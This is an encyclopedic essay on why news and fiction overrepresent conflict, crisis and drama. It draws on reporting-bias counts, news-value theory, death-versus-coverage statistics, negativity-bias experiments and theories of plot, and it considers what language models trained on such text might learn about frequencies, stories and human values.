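# Overrepresentation of conflict, crisis and drama in news and fiction corpora

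## The question and the terms it needs

News favours events that are sudden, harmful or rare, and fiction usually centres on a conflict, so murder, rescue and passion take up more room in print than in most people's lives. Linguists, media scholars and psychologists have each studied part of this imbalance. It now matters to artificial intelligence as well, because companies train chatbots on enormous collections of text that include news and novels. A chatbot trained this way might overestimate how common violence is, or it might write melodrama. If it learned what people care about from these texts, it might also give too much weight to heroism, romance and catastrophe and too little to continuity and contentment.

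The clearest evidence that text overrepresents dramatic events comes from word counts. In *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, Gordon and Van Durme (2013) looked up verbs and verb phrases in a Google dataset of short word sequences, counted in about a trillion words of web text from around 2006. "Murdered" appeared 2,843,529 times and "breathed" 725,034 times, although people breathe far more often than they murder. "Was late" appeared 368,922 times and "was on time" 23,997 times. The true ratio of late to punctual arrivals is unknown, but fifteen to one is hard to believe.

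The same table also includes ordinary actions, and "spoke" (11,577,917) and "laughed" (3,904,519) both appear more often than "murdered". Some of the differences have little to do with drama. "Inhaled" appears nearly six times as often as "exhaled", though people exhale as often as they inhale.

Gordon and Van Durme ran a second count using Knext, a program that parses sentences and extracts general claims such as "a person may hug a person". Knext extracted 41,215 claims that a person may breathe and 16,890 that a person may murder someone, reversing the order in the web counts. The order changed partly because Knext discards any claim about murder that lacks a victim. It was also run on different texts, including newswire, Wikipedia, blogs and out-of-copyright books. The gap between late and punctual widened to 31,168 against 14. The size of the skew, and for some pairs its direction, therefore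 depends on what is counted and in which texts. Neither count comes near real frequencies, since even with Knext there are only two or three mentions of breathing for each murder.

### Why people leave the ordinary unsaid

Part of the explanation comes from the philosopher Paul Grice (1913–1988), who treated conversation as cooperative, with rules that speakers mostly follow without noticing. Under his maxim of quantity, as given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice*, speakers should be as informative as the exchange requires and no more informative than that. A friend back from the shops who mentions that she breathed the whole way there breaks the second requirement. Her listener will assume she had a reason to mention it, and will probably ask whether she has been ill.

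Grice's maxim explains why people rarely write about breathing, but it does less to explain why they write so much about murder. Gordon and Van Durme add another motive, which they regard as more psychological or social than linguistic. People want to be interesting, and some topics interest people however rare or common the events are. Rarity alone does not get an event reported. A scratch on the left bicep may be less common than a pregnancy, but it matters too little for anyone to write about. Importance can also get common or expected events reported. Reports of a forest fire give the houses lost and the people hurt, but mostly don't mention the chipmunks. Sports pages, tabloids and encyclopedias also over-report different things.

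Reporting bias is the gap between how often things happen and how often people write about them. (Medical researchers use the same phrase for the selective publication of trial results, which is a separate problem.) Some computer scientists use it more narrowly. In *Verb Physics*, Forbes and Choi (2017) use it to mean that people rarely state the obvious, such as that a house is bigger than its owner. They also found that text often implies these unstated facts. The sentence "Tyler entered his house", for example, implies that the house is bigger than Tyler. A model that combined many such clues with a small number of human judgements reached 75% accuracy overall on one of the paper's test tasks, against 44% for always guessing the most common answer. Gordon and Van Durme give similar examples, such as "I hadn't slept in days", which implies that people normally sleep every day. Ordinary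 facts are therefore under-reported but can still be partly recovered from text, at least for physical facts and daily habits.

The selection factor of a kind of event is its share of the text divided by its share of real events. A factor above 1 means that the text overrepresents the event, and one below 1 means that it underrepresents it. Gordon and Van Durme compared crash figures for travel in the United States in 2006 with mentions of crashes in the web data. The shares and factors below are calculated from their counts for three kinds of vehicle.

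| Vehicle | Crashes | Share of crashes | Web mentions | Share of mentions | Selection factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 4,341,688 | 97.7% | 1,748,832 | 66.7% | 0.68 |
| Motorcycle | 101,474 | 2.3% | 269,158 | 10.3% | 4.5 |
| Aeroplane | 83 | 0.002% | 603,933 | 23.0% | about 12,300 |

Per mile travelled, a motorcycle was some 650 times as likely to crash as a plane, but the web text had fewer than half as many mentions of motorcycle crashes as of plane crashes. These factors are rough. The web is not confined to the United States or to 2006, one famous disaster can fill thousands of pages, and some of the mentions will come from films and jokes. The factors also depend on which other events are in the table. Adding stubbed toes, which are very common but which almost nobody writes about, would raise all three factors, including the car's. The ratio between any two factors would stay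 the same, with a plane crash drawing about 18,000 times as many mentions as a car crash. What a human or machine reader can work out about the world from text with such factors in it is a separate mathematical question with its own answer.

### Words for drama and its absence

News values are the criteria editors use to judge whether an event is worth reporting. Audiences have a negativity bias, which is the tendency to pay more attention and react more strongly to bad things than to equally large good ones. Researchers use the term valence for how good or bad something is, whether that is a single word, a whole article or the event it describes.

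Negative valence and drama overlap but are not the same. In the web data, "won the race" occurs 66,011 times and "lost the race" 10,430 times, although most races have at least as many losers as winners. Mentions of winning an Academy Award outnumber mentions of being nominated for one by about three to one. In both cases, the happy outcome is overrepresented because it stands out.

In fiction, narrative conflict is opposition between a character's aim and an obstacle, which may be another person, a circumstance or the character's own wishes. Narrative tension is the reader's uncertainty and concern about how the story will turn out. A reader who already knows how a quarrel ends still sees conflict in it but feels little tension.

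Dramatic goods and harms are those that make striking events. A rescue from a burning house and a love affair that survives a family feud are dramatic goods, while murders and earthquakes are dramatic harms. Quiet goods consist in things going on well, such as ten years of good health or the company of a spouse at breakfast. They are hard to report because they don't happen at a particular moment. A newspaper can report that a bridge fell down on Tuesday, but it has nothing to report on the days the bridge stood. Quiet harms, such as a lonely decade or a bad back, are hard to report for the same reason. The record therefore favors events over conditions, and it leaves out some misery as well as quiet goods.

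### What a language model takes from text

A language model is a program that estimates how likely each possible next word, or part of a word, is to follow a given text. In pretraining, developers have the model predict each next word or part of a word in a very large corpus (a body of text collected for study or training). After each prediction, they adjust the model's internal numbers to make what actually came next slightly more likely. The result is a base model, which will continue almost any text in kind. Given the opening of a crime report, for example, it produces more crime report. In post-training, developers turn the base model into an assistant by training it on examples of good answers and rewarding answers that human raters or automated checks score highly. This changes which continuations it tends to produce. The written record's tilt toward conflict, crisis and drama enters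 the model during pretraining, and post-training may weaken that tilt or replace it with a different one.

A learner is any system that forms its picture of the world or of human values from data. Knext was a crude learner that tallied claims. A language model does something subtler, but its pretraining still rewards it for matching the text rather than the world. After perfect pretraining on the 2006 web, a base model left to write freely would produce "murdered" about four times as often as "breathed", and that would be a correct prediction about web text. Gordon and Van Durme grant that the distorted frequencies are the useful ones for some purposes. A program that analyses grammar, for example, relies on how often "cat" is the subject of "meow", not on how often cats meow.

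Some researchers expect machines to learn human values as well as facts from writing. The best-known advocate is Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. His book *Human Compatible* (2019) proposes three principles for AI, which he restates in the chapter *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*: the machine's only objective is to realise human preferences, it starts out uncertain about them, and the ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour. The machine begins with a prior (a spread of initial guesses about what people want) and revises it as it observes their behaviour.

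In *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe*, an 80,000 Hours interview about the book, Russell pointed out that people learn about each other from novels, by seeing what the characters choose and sometimes why. He thought machines could build a general prior about human preferences from the same material, then refine it for each person they deal with. He had made the larger claim in an earlier talk, *3 principles for creating safer AI* (Russell, 2017), where he gave the quantity of writing as a reason for optimism. Machines will read everything, he said, and most of what is written is about "human beings doing things and other people getting upset about it."

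That remark was a joke, but it describes the tilt quite exactly, and Russell counts the tilt in the machine's favour. He has a point, because neighbours' fury about a burglary is evidence of what they value, however rare burglaries are. But their anger is weaker evidence of how much they value an evening when nobody breaks in. In the questions after the talk, Russell conceded that books are "very biased in the evidence they contain", though he meant a bias towards writing about kings, princes and elite white men. He still expected a well-designed machine to interpret the evidence correctly.

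Unlike Russell's machines, today's chatbots are not pretrained to treat a novel as evidence about preferences or to track their uncertainty about them. Any values they have come from post-training or as a by-product of predicting text. The worry about drama applies to both designs, but Russell's has a specific part where the correction would be made, the machine's model of how books come to be written.

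### Beliefs, stories and values

People who worry about the tilt often conflate three claims. The claim about beliefs is that the learner misjudges how often things happen, for example by greatly overestimating the number of plane crashes. The claim about stories is that it puts too much drama in its fiction. The claim about values is that it gives dramatic goods and harms too much weight against quiet ones when it advises people or makes choices for them.

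Any of these could be true without the others. A crime novelist may kill someone in every book, know the national homicide rate and want a quiet life. Likewise, a language model could put a murder in every story it is asked for, because many stories in its corpus contain one, and still answer a question about murder rates correctly, because the corpus also includes the official figures. Conversely, an assistant that writes bland stories may still overestimate the crime rate.

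The evidence has to differ accordingly. A researcher can usually test a model's beliefs by asking it how common something is and comparing the answer with a count, such as the 83 plane crashes. Gordon and Van Durme's figures measure web text and the output of Knext, so they do not directly show what a modern language model would answer.

Stories have no correct amount of drama. Fiction by people is already far more eventful than life, so "too much" has to mean more than human authors include or more than readers want. A model's stories could contain less drama than either.

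Values are the hardest to test. No statistical office publishes how much a rescue should count against a decade of good health, and thoughtful people disagree about it. The natural method is to give a model choices between outcomes and compare its answers with what people choose on reflection, but a mistaken belief can look like a strange value. Suppose an assistant advises a mother against letting her nine-year-old walk to school. It may think kidnapping is much more common than it is, or it may know the odds and give too little weight to a child's ordinary freedom. The advice alone would not show which. A tester can supply the true odds and ask again. If the advice changes, the belief was the problem. If it stays the same, the tester has some reason to look at the values.

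## How news selects events and what that does to coverage

A parent who overestimates the risk of kidnapping probably got the idea from the news, since very few people ever witness one. Every report may have been accurate, but the selection of events was misleading. Suppose that on the same night in an American city, a stranger shoots a man in a car park and another man of the same age dies at home of a heart attack after twenty years of high blood pressure. The local paper runs a story about the shooting the next day, but it will probably never run one about the heart attack.

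### From an event to a story

The best-known account of why some events become news is *The Structure of Foreign News* (1965), by the Norwegian peace researchers Johan Galtung and Mari Holmboe Ruge. It lists twelve factors that help an event get reported and checks some of them against Norwegian newspapers' coverage of crises in Congo, Cuba and Cyprus. The first factor, frequency, is the time an event takes to unfold. An event that takes about as long as the gap between two editions is more likely to be reported. One of the paper's examples is a murder, which begins and ends between one morning's paper and the next, so the reporter has a complete story. A dam takes years to build, so the press covers its opening rather than its construction.

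The man with high blood pressure was ill for some 7,300 days, and on almost none of them did anything happen that a reporter could have written up. His death itself was sudden, but it fails on another of the factors, unexpectedness. Nearly 2,000 Americans die of heart disease every day. As Hannah Ritchie and two colleagues remark in Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (2025), a headline about it would read the same tomorrow as it did yesterday. (Our World in Data is a website that publishes statistics and research on large global problems.)

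Galtung and Ruge also suggested that so much news is bad partly because bad events tend to happen faster than good ones. Raising a child takes about twenty years and building a house takes months, but a road accident can kill a person in a second and a fire can destroy a house in a night. More can therefore go wrong than right between two editions of a daily paper. If that is correct, a daily paper would lean towards bad news even if its readers had no preference for it, while a paper published once every fifty years might lead with the fall in the death rate from cancer.

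They also thought events were more likely to become news if they involved particular people doing things. A shooting has a victim, a killer and perhaps a witness, while a blocked artery has no culprit. Ritchie and her colleagues similarly argue that people who die from common causes soon become statistics, while those who die in rare events have a face, a name and a story, which makes readers more likely to click. A heart patient may well be named in the paper, but in an obituary, which is prompted by his death and describes his life.

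Galtung and Ruge expected that an event scoring low on some factors could still become news on the strength of others. Fame can compensate in this way. The cardiac arrest of Damar Hamlin, an American football player, was widely reported in January 2023. He collapsed on the field during a televised game and survived. The event was sudden and unexpected in a man of 24, and millions of people saw it happen.

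A shooting continues to produce news after it happens, as police arrest someone, prosecutors charge him, a trial opens and a judge passes sentence, each on a known date. The amount of text about a kind of event therefore depends on both how often such events make the news and how many articles each reported case gets, and a count of articles combines the two. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that newspapers cover half of all homicides with six articles each, and one in a thousand deaths from heart disease with one article each. Homicides would then get three articles per death and heart disease 0.001, a ratio of 3,000 to one. Selection would account for a factor of 500 and follow-up articles for a factor of six.

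Later scholars revised the list of factors, which are now usually called news values. *What Is News? Galtung and Ruge Revisited* (2001), by the British journalism researchers Tony Harcup and Deirdre O'Neill, compared the list with stories in three national newspapers and found that it had no proper place for entertainment, celebrities or good news. In 2017 they repeated the study across a wider range of British media and arrived at fifteen values. Conflict and drama were each listed separately from bad news, while good news and follow-up stories were kept from their 2001 list.

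These lists are limited as evidence about selection because their makers worked from stories that editors had already published. Counting the printed stories that contain a conflict does not show that editors preferred conflict unless the researcher also knows which events they passed over. Most kinds of events have no complete record to compare with the coverage, but deaths do.

### Deaths against articles

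The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) records every death in the United States, with one underlying cause for each. For 2023, Our World in Data selected the twelve most common causes and added homicide, drug overdose and terrorism because the media give them so much attention. These fifteen causes accounted for 76% of American deaths that year. Our World in Data then used Media Cloud, an open archive of news articles, to count the coverage of each cause in the New York Times and the Washington Post and on the Fox News website.

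Heart disease and cancer caused 56% of the deaths and received 7% of the coverage, while homicide and terrorism together received more than half. In the New York Times, homicide's share of coverage was 43 times its share of deaths, and terrorism's was more than 18,000 times. These ratios are the selection factors defined earlier. Heart disease, with 29% of the deaths and 2.8% of the paper's coverage, has a factor of about 0.1, so the paper ran about 450 times as many articles per death on homicide as on heart disease.

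Acisu (2025) describes the counting method in a document that accompanies the article and shares its title. To be counted, a news article had to contain a keyword for the cause, and related words had to appear within a thousand words of each other. The second condition was meant to filter out passing mentions. Without it, the number of matching articles was often at least twice as high, partly because obituaries name a cause of death without discussing it further. For rarely covered causes, such as stroke and kidney disease, excluding those mentions reduced coverage even further.

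The exact factors may not be reliable. The keywords for homicide include "assault", "domestic violence" and "violent crime", so an article about a mugging that the victim survived could count as homicide coverage, while the homicide figure it is compared with includes only people who died. The heart disease search was also broad and included articles about cardiologists and blood pressure, but one of its published search terms reads "hease heart", presumably a typo for "disease", which may have made it miss some articles. These problems don't come close to explaining the difference. Even if only one in four of the "homicide" articles had concerned a killing, the factor would still be above ten.

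The terrorism figure is much less reliable because it rests on only 16 deaths in the whole country. With 32 deaths, the factor would have halved even if the newspaper's coverage had stayed the same. The factor implies that terrorism made up about 12% of the New York Times articles that the search found, and many of those must have concerned the Hamas attack on Israel in October 2023 and the war that followed. Acisu's method counts articles about terrorism in foreign conflicts but compares them with American deaths only. The figure is best read as showing that newspapers heavily covered something that killed almost nobody in the United States.

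The three outlets differed little. Fox News gave somewhat more attention to homicide and the New York Times to terrorism, but all three distributions of coverage were far closer to one another than to the distribution of deaths. Acisu ran the same searches on a collection of more than 200 American news sources and got similar shares, with rather more on cancer and COVID-19 and slightly less on terrorism. The coverage did not match deaths worldwide either. Malaria and tuberculosis, which kill many people outside the United States, got almost no coverage. Left-wing and right-wing papers mostly share this imbalance, so including both in a corpus would probably do little to correct it.

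A newspaper that gives homicide too much space every year could still show the trend if it printed more about homicide in years when more people died that way. According to Our World in Data, *Media bias in portrayals of mortality risks* (Isch, 2025) compared newspaper coverage with death rates and found that changes in death rates explained only a tiny fraction of the changes in coverage. Death rates from heart disease and cancer in the United States have fallen greatly since the 1990s, but the decline was too gradual to be news on any particular day.

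Readers seem to get trends wrong. In 23 of the 27 Gallup surveys on the question since 1993, most Americans said that crime had risen over the past year, although it fell substantially over the whole period. The Pew Research Center found in 2024 that 33% of American adults who often got local crime news were extremely concerned about crime affecting them or their family, compared with 10% of those who rarely or never got it. People who already worry about crime may look for news of it, so the survey cannot show how much of the worry came from the news.

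News coverage of an event can also depend on what else happened that day. In *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief* (2007), Thomas Eisensee and David Strömberg studied about 5,000 natural disasters between 1968 and 2002. A disaster that struck during the Olympic Games, or at another time when television had plenty to show, was less likely to appear on American network news, and the United States was less likely to send relief. They also estimated that a food shortage, which can unfold over months rather than on a single day, has to kill almost 40,000 people to have the same chance of coverage as a volcano that kills one.

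### The audience's share of the blame

Our World in Data puts some of the responsibility on readers. Media companies need traffic, and people would rather click on a story about murder than one about kidney disease. The popularity of true-crime podcasts and disaster films suggests that this appetite extends well beyond news. Ritchie and her colleagues describe a feedback loop in which readers give rare events more attention and editors respond by covering them more. They add that a newspaper filled with stories about heart disease and kidney failure would soon go out of business.

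Psychologists trace part of the appetite for bad news to negativity bias. Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues' *Negativity drives online news consumption* (2023) reviews evidence that infants attend more to negative things, that adults respond to them quickly and automatically, and that people give bad information more weight than good when they judge others and make decisions. The usual explanation is evolutionary, since animals that notice threats early live longer. *How COVID-19 News Affect Older Adults’ Mental Health* adds another explanation, that people learn the bias from a community that feels threatened by uncertainty and conflict. Either way, the bias could make bad news profitable.

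The broadest test of whether people everywhere react more strongly to negative news is Soroka, Fournier and Nir's *Cross-national evidence of a negativity bias in psychophysiological reactions to news* (2019), which covered 17 countries on six continents. According to Warren's summary for the British Psychological Society, *People's responses to news clips suggest there is a greater market* (2019), the 1,156 participants watched BBC news clips while sensors recorded their heart rate variability and skin conductance, which rises with sweat and so with arousal. Each person saw five international stories, some good (a zoo releasing gorillas into the wild) and some bad (a United Nations war crimes investigation), and then one good and one bad story from their own country.

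On average, the bad news produced stronger reactions on both measures, but individuals varied greatly. As a clip grew more negative, most people's estimated physical response rose, but many people's stayed the same or fell. Nationality explained little of this variation. The bias was not statistically significant in every country, according to *News consumers differ widely in their preferences for negative or positive content*, a release from the University of Michigan, Soroka's own university. A later Michigan release, *Political divide?*, describes those who reacted more to good news as a sizable minority. A follow-up by the same researchers looked at whether conservatives have a stronger negativity bias than liberals, as some smaller studies had suggested, and found people who reacted more to bad news and people who reacted more to good news all along the political spectrum.

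The average result seems fairly robust. *Cross-national evidence of a negativity bias in psychophysiological reactions to news*, an entry in FORRT's database of replication attempts, lists one replication, by Dubèl and colleagues in 2024. They published their plan in advance, used enough participants, and reported "suggestive evidence" that negative news raises skin conductance. The database records this as a success, though the team's wording is cautious.

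The experiment's design limits what it can show about demand. Participants did not choose the clips, and someone who sweated during a report on war crimes might have switched it off if given the choice. The clips also differed in many ways besides how good or bad the news was, and the seven each person saw are a small sample of the world's news. Soroka and colleagues concluded that newsrooms may have more room for positive stories than the saying "if it bleeds, it leads" implies.

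### One negative word in a headline

Robertson and colleagues could observe which headlines people chose to click on Upworthy, a website that started in 2012, marketed itself as a source of positive news and for a time reached more people than the New York Times. Its editors commonly had to write 25 headlines for a single story. They picked the most promising and showed them to different visitors at random, and the site recorded how often each one drew a click. Because visitors were assigned at random, a difference in clicks between two headlines for the same story reflects the headlines rather than the visitors or the news.

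The archive held 22,743 of these experiments, and 12,448 remained after the researchers applied filters they had fixed in advance. Those contained 53,699 headlines, which visitors saw more than 205 million times. The team used standard word lists to count positive and negative words. "Wrong", "bad" and "awful" were the most common negative words. In a headline of average length, about fifteen words, each additional negative word raised the click rate by 2.3%, and each additional positive word lowered it by 1.0%. These changes are relative to an average click rate of 1.39%, so one more negative word added roughly three clicks per 10,000 views.

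The negative words often came from the headline's phrasing rather than the event. Upworthy's readers could be expected to welcome the end of Proposition 8, California's ban on same-sex marriage. One headline for its story on the subject announced that the Supreme Court had made millions of people very happy, while another for the same story predicted that everyone would look back in ten years and feel embarrassed that the law had ever existed.

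Robertson and colleagues predicted that sad, frightening and angry words would raise clicks and that joyful words would lower them. They were right about sadness and joy, but frightening words lowered clicks by about as much as sad words raised them, and the result for anger was inconclusive. If people pay attention to bad news because it warns them of danger, fear should raise clicks more than sadness does. The researchers suggest that fear and anger may matter more when people decide what to share, which others can see, than when they decide privately what to read. They couldn't test this because their data don't include shares.

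The Upworthy headline experiments are the cleanest evidence available that negative language draws readers, but the effect is small. Even if it kept compounding with each negative word, a headline of fifteen negative words would get only about 40% more clicks than one with none. Small advantages can still add up in a newsroom that tests its headlines every day and keeps the winners, and editors who watch the results may learn to write more negatively in general. Because each experiment compared headlines for the same story, the data cannot show how many readers would choose a story about a shooting over one about a heart attack.

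Negativity bias is a poor explanation for that choice. Both men are dead and both families are grieving, so a preference for bad over good can't explain why one death is chosen over the other. Yet homicide and heart disease differ by a factor of several hundred in the New York Times. Nor can it explain why the famine gets far less coverage than the volcano, even though the famine is worse. Suddenness, surprise and the presence of someone to blame can account for these gaps. Negativity bias helps more with the question of why a day's news contains more disasters than pleasant surprises, though there is evidence that the question's premise is wrong.

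### Most news posts are not negative

Talaga, Batorski and Wojcieszak (2025), in *Negative news posts are less prevalent and generate lower user engagement*, analysed 6,081,134 Facebook posts that 97 news organisations published between January 2020 and April 2024. The organisations, which included tabloids and serious papers, were from the United States, the United Kingdom, Ireland, Poland, France and Spain. The researchers labelled several thousand posts by hand and trained a language model to label the rest as negative or not. They estimated that 12.6% of posts were negative, with a margin from about 11% to 15%.

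That figure describes a typical post from a typical outlet on a typical day, so outlets that post constantly do not dominate it. In the raw collection, the share was 14.8%, ranging from 10.7% in the United States to 19.7% in France. Political posts were no more negative on average than posts about sport, celebrities or the weather. American political posts were less negative than those elsewhere.

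Negative posts also drew about 15% fewer reactions (likes and similar responses) and 13% fewer comments than other posts. For political news, the gaps were 17% and 18%. The number of shares did not differ significantly. Talaga and colleagues estimate that negative posts received between 10.2% and 13.1% of all engagement, in line with their proportion of posts.

The definition of "negative" was fairly broad, so it probably doesn't explain the low figure of 12.6%. It covered bad events, such as crimes and disasters, as well as neutral events that a journalist had described in a negative tone. A post about either of the two deaths would presumably qualify. The model's accuracy is a more serious worry. It scored 0.91 on hand-labelled posts, where 1 is perfect, but about half of those posts were negative, against roughly one in seven in the full collection. A modest error rate distorts the result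 more when negative posts are rare. If the model wrongly flagged 5% of the posts that weren't negative, those mistakes would make up more than a quarter of the posts it called negative. Any negative posts it missed would have the opposite effect. The true share could be some points higher or lower than 12.6%, but it seems unlikely to be as high as half.

The finding contradicts what many researchers assume. Soroka and colleagues, for example, start from the premise that news coverage of current affairs is "predominantly negative". Both may be right about different bodies of news. Sacerdote, Sehgal and Cook, whose 2020 study Talaga and colleagues cite, looked only at reports on COVID-19 and classed 91% of those in American outlets as negative, compared with 54% elsewhere. An outlet's Facebook page also carries football results and celebrity weddings. Editors choose which articles to post there,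 and research is mixed on whether they favour gloomier or softer ones. When Talaga and colleagues checked their own data, the labels for posts matched those for the full articles about 82% of the time.

### Clicks up, reactions down

The Facebook result, in which negativity put readers off, is harder to reconcile with the Upworthy result, in which it attracted them. Talaga and colleagues offer one explanation. Upworthy was a single publisher with its own audience, and in their data the effect of negativity varied a good deal in size and direction from outlet to outlet. They argue that the advantage of negative news disappears once a study includes enough different outlets. They may be right about the risk of generalising from one website, but the two studies also measured such different things that their results need not contradict each other.

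Robertson and colleagues varied the wording of headlines about the same event. Talaga and colleagues compared Facebook posts about different events, so a negative post might be about a bus crash and a non-negative one about a royal baby. Readers can prefer the gloomier of two headlines about the baby and still respond more warmly to the baby than to the crash. The Facebook data don't show how readers would have responded to the same story in different words. Because their negative label combines bad events with negative tone, the data also can't show whether one attracts readers while the other repels them.

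The responses also differ. A click is private, takes no thought and comes before the person has read the story, while a reaction or comment is visible to friends and usually comes after at least a glance at the post. Plenty of people would open a report about the man in the car park, but fewer would want to "like" it. Facebook also offers "sad" and "angry" buttons, but the data combined all the reactions, though Talaga and colleagues doubt that this hides much. A story with a 15% lower total could still have had as many readers, or more, because nobody counted the people who read it without reacting.

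Sharing falls somewhere between the two. In *Negative online news articles are shared more to social media*, Watson, van der Linden and colleagues (2024) found that users post more links to negative articles on news websites. Talaga and colleagues instead counted how often people passed on what a news organisation had already posted on its own page. Someone who goes to the trouble of posting a link has already decided that the article matters, so the two studies may cover different people in different moods.

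Finally, the Upworthy experiment and the observational Facebook study support different conclusions. Upworthy assigned headlines at random and knew how often each one had appeared, so the researchers could calculate clicks per view. The Facebook data record how many reactions a post received but not how many people saw it. Facebook's software decides whose feed a post enters, and if it showed negative posts to fewer people, reactions would fall even if every reader liked bad news as much as good. Talaga and colleagues adjusted for the outlet, the country, the day and whether the post was political, which rules out many other explanations but not this one. Their study is the better guide to what a large and varied set of news outlets publishes on Facebook, while the Upworthy experiment is stronger evidence of how a negative word affects a reader's choice.

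The low share of negative posts is also compatible with the figures on deaths, because a topic can take up little of the coverage and still be heavily overrepresented if it takes up far less of real life. Suppose an outlet publishes a hundred posts on an ordinary day, 13 of them negative, including two about local killings. In most cities, far fewer than two in every hundred events that day would be killings, so a reader who took the page as a sample of city life would greatly overestimate how common murder is.

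The other 87 posts are not a sample of ordinary life either. Talaga and colleagues' label has only two values, so it groups neutral news with positive news, and a post about a cup final counts the same as one about light rain. They did not set out to measure drama. Like the shooting, a last-minute winning goal or a celebrity engagement gets into the paper partly because it is sudden, surprising and full of named people. Cheerful news can therefore be as skewed towards striking events as bad news, and a count of negative posts would not detect this.

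## Why stories are built on conflict, and what happens in them

Novelists, unlike newspapers, aren't limited to things that have happened. They could write about a year in which nobody quarrels, falls in love or dies, but few do. Critics have argued for more than a century over whether stories need conflict or writers are just used to including it. If stories need it, fiction will always contain more conflict than life does, but if it is a habit, the amount could vary a good deal between traditions, genres and authors.

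### Wills and obstacles

The French critic Ferdinand Brunetière (1849–1906) looked for one thing that all plays have in common. In "The Law of the Drama" (1894; reprinted in English in *European Theories of the Drama*), he concluded that audiences go to the theatre to see "a will striving towards a goal". In Molière's *The School for Wives*, for example, Arnolphe wants to marry Agnès because he thinks her too stupid to be unfaithful. A young man, Horace, gets in his way, and the play is about whether Arnolphe will succeed.

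Brunetière sorted plays by the kind of obstacle the hero's will meets. If nobody could overcome the obstacle, as with fate or a frenzied passion, the play is a tragedy. If the obstacle is a prejudice or a social convention, the hero has a chance, and the play is a drama in the narrower sense. The play is a comedy if two evenly matched wills oppose each other, and a farce if the obstacle is a freak of fortune.

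Brunetière did not apply his law of the drama to all stories. He said that Lesage's novel *Gil Blas* and Beaumarchais's play *The Marriage of Figaro* have the same setting and the same character. But Figaro has one definite aim, to keep the Count away from his bride, and invents scheme after scheme to achieve it. Gil Blas drifts from job to job as luck takes him, working for a gang of highway robbers, a doctor and a canon. Brunetière called the novel the opposite of drama because it shows what the outside world does to a person. In his view, a novel with a weak-willed hero and little conflict was perfectly normal.

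The American critic Brander Matthews, who claimed some credit in *Playwrights on Playmaking* for spreading the law, put more stress on the fight itself. He wrote that audiences want to see a conflict between one character and another. He too was distinguishing plays from other kinds of story, but teachers of writing later told novelists and short-story writers that they needed conflict as well.

The law does not fit all plays either. The critic William Archer answered Brunetière in 1912, in a chapter that the same anthology reprints in part. He pointed out that Agamemnon does not struggle against Clytemnestra before she traps him, and that Othello does not fight Iago because he doesn't know they are in conflict. In the balcony scene of *Romeo and Juliet*, the lovers' wills agree completely. *Robinson Crusoe* is one long struggle against obstacles, but Archer thought only a writer of pantomimes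 could see a drama in it.

Archer accepted that people love a fight and that most plays probably contain one. But he thought the essence of drama was crisis, meaning a rapid change in someone's fortunes, and he left gradual change to the novel. In one of his examples, most bankrupts are ruined through years of small disappointments, which can make an excellent novel but hardly ever a play. Playwrights prefer the man who opens a telegram at breakfast and learns that he has lost everything. Gradual events, such as the building of a dam, are similarly hard for a daily newspaper to cover.

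Archer's version is more useful for understanding what fiction leaves out, because a story can do without an opponent and still pass over everything that happens slowly. He welcomed attempts by playwrights of his day to show life at its most humdrum. But he noted that Maurice Maeterlinck, who had praised the hidden depth of an old man sitting quietly by his lamp, filled his own plays with crises, many of them violent.

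### What makes a tale worth telling

In the 1960s the American linguist William Labov and his colleagues recorded people telling stories about their own lives, often by asking whether they had ever been in serious danger of being killed. In *The Transformation of Experience in Narrative Syntax* (1972), he argued that every storyteller has to fend off the question "So what?" by showing, in the middle of the tale, that what happened was frightening, strange or funny. The recordings do show that speakers feel obliged to justify taking up a listener's time. But because Labov's question asked for danger, they can't show how often people tell such stories unprompted.

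The American psychologist Jerome Bruner argued in *The Narrative Construction of Reality* (1991) that a story needs an expected order of things and a breach of it. A diner whose restaurant meal follows the usual script has little reason to tell anyone about it, unless something unexpected happens, such as the waiter sitting down and eating the soup. A breach is a weaker requirement than conflict, since it can be a pleasant surprise with no opponent. Bruner's account also fits Gordon and Van Durme's finding that writers leave out the ordinary but often imply it. The story about the waiter, for example, makes sense only to someone who knows what waiters normally do.

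The American novelist Ursula K. Le Guin accepted that exciting stories crowd out ordinary ones and thought this was partly a choice. By her figures in *The Carrier Bag Theory of Fiction* (1986), prehistoric people in temperate and tropical regions got 65 to 80 per cent of their food by gathering plants, yet mammoth hunters dominate cave art and the modern imagination. The hunters also brought home meat and ivory, but she thought their story made the difference, because an account of picking one wild oat after another cannot compete with one of a friend's death under a falling mammoth.

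Her argument describes something close to a selection factor, because most of the food came from one activity and most of the stories from another. The evidence is thin, since cave paintings are not a sample of what people said to each other, and she was writing as a novelist rather than an archaeologist. But the argument illustrates how a record can misrepresent a way of life even if it contains no lies.

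Le Guin blamed the hero for three rules of fiction: that a plot should fly straight at its target like a spear, that a story's central concern is conflict, and that a story is no good without him. She had read a writing manual that compared a story to a battle, and she compared the novel to a bag instead. It holds people and things in relation to one another, and conflict is one of those relations. She described her own science fiction as full of missions that fail and people who don't understand. She thought a gripping tale about wild oats was possible, though she never claimed it was easy.

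### Stories in four parts

Chinese poets used a four-part pattern that later spread to Korea and Japan, where it is known as kishōtenketsu. Oh (2025) lists the parts as introduction, development, twist or climax, and conclusion in *Kishōtenketsu and its potential applications to prose writing*. In a made-up example, a woman plants tulip bulbs in October. She covers the bed against the frost. In an office across town, a clerk looks up from her ledger. There are tulips on the clerk's desk. The third part seems unrelated to the first two until the fourth connects them, and no character keeps another from getting what they want.

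*The significance of plot without conflict*, a 2012 essay from the blog Still Eating Oranges, attributes the belief that plots need conflict to Western insularity. According to the essay, Chinese and Japanese writers have for centuries used a structure that creates interest through exposition and contrast, with no conflict built in. *The Moon Is Beautiful Tonight*, published in The Millions, gives a similar explanation. Its author, whose workshop friends often told her that her stories lacked conflict, admits that she is generalising.

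A more cautious version is that the pattern allows conflict but does not require it. Oh says that conflict may be present without driving the story. The encyclopedia article *Kishōtenketsu* makes the same point with *Parasite* (2019), a South Korean film that uses the pattern and ends in several killings. Some sceptics argue that any story that ends in reconciliation must have had a conflict to reconcile. But in the tulip story, the fourth part reconciles two halves of the plot, and the woman and the clerk were never at odds.

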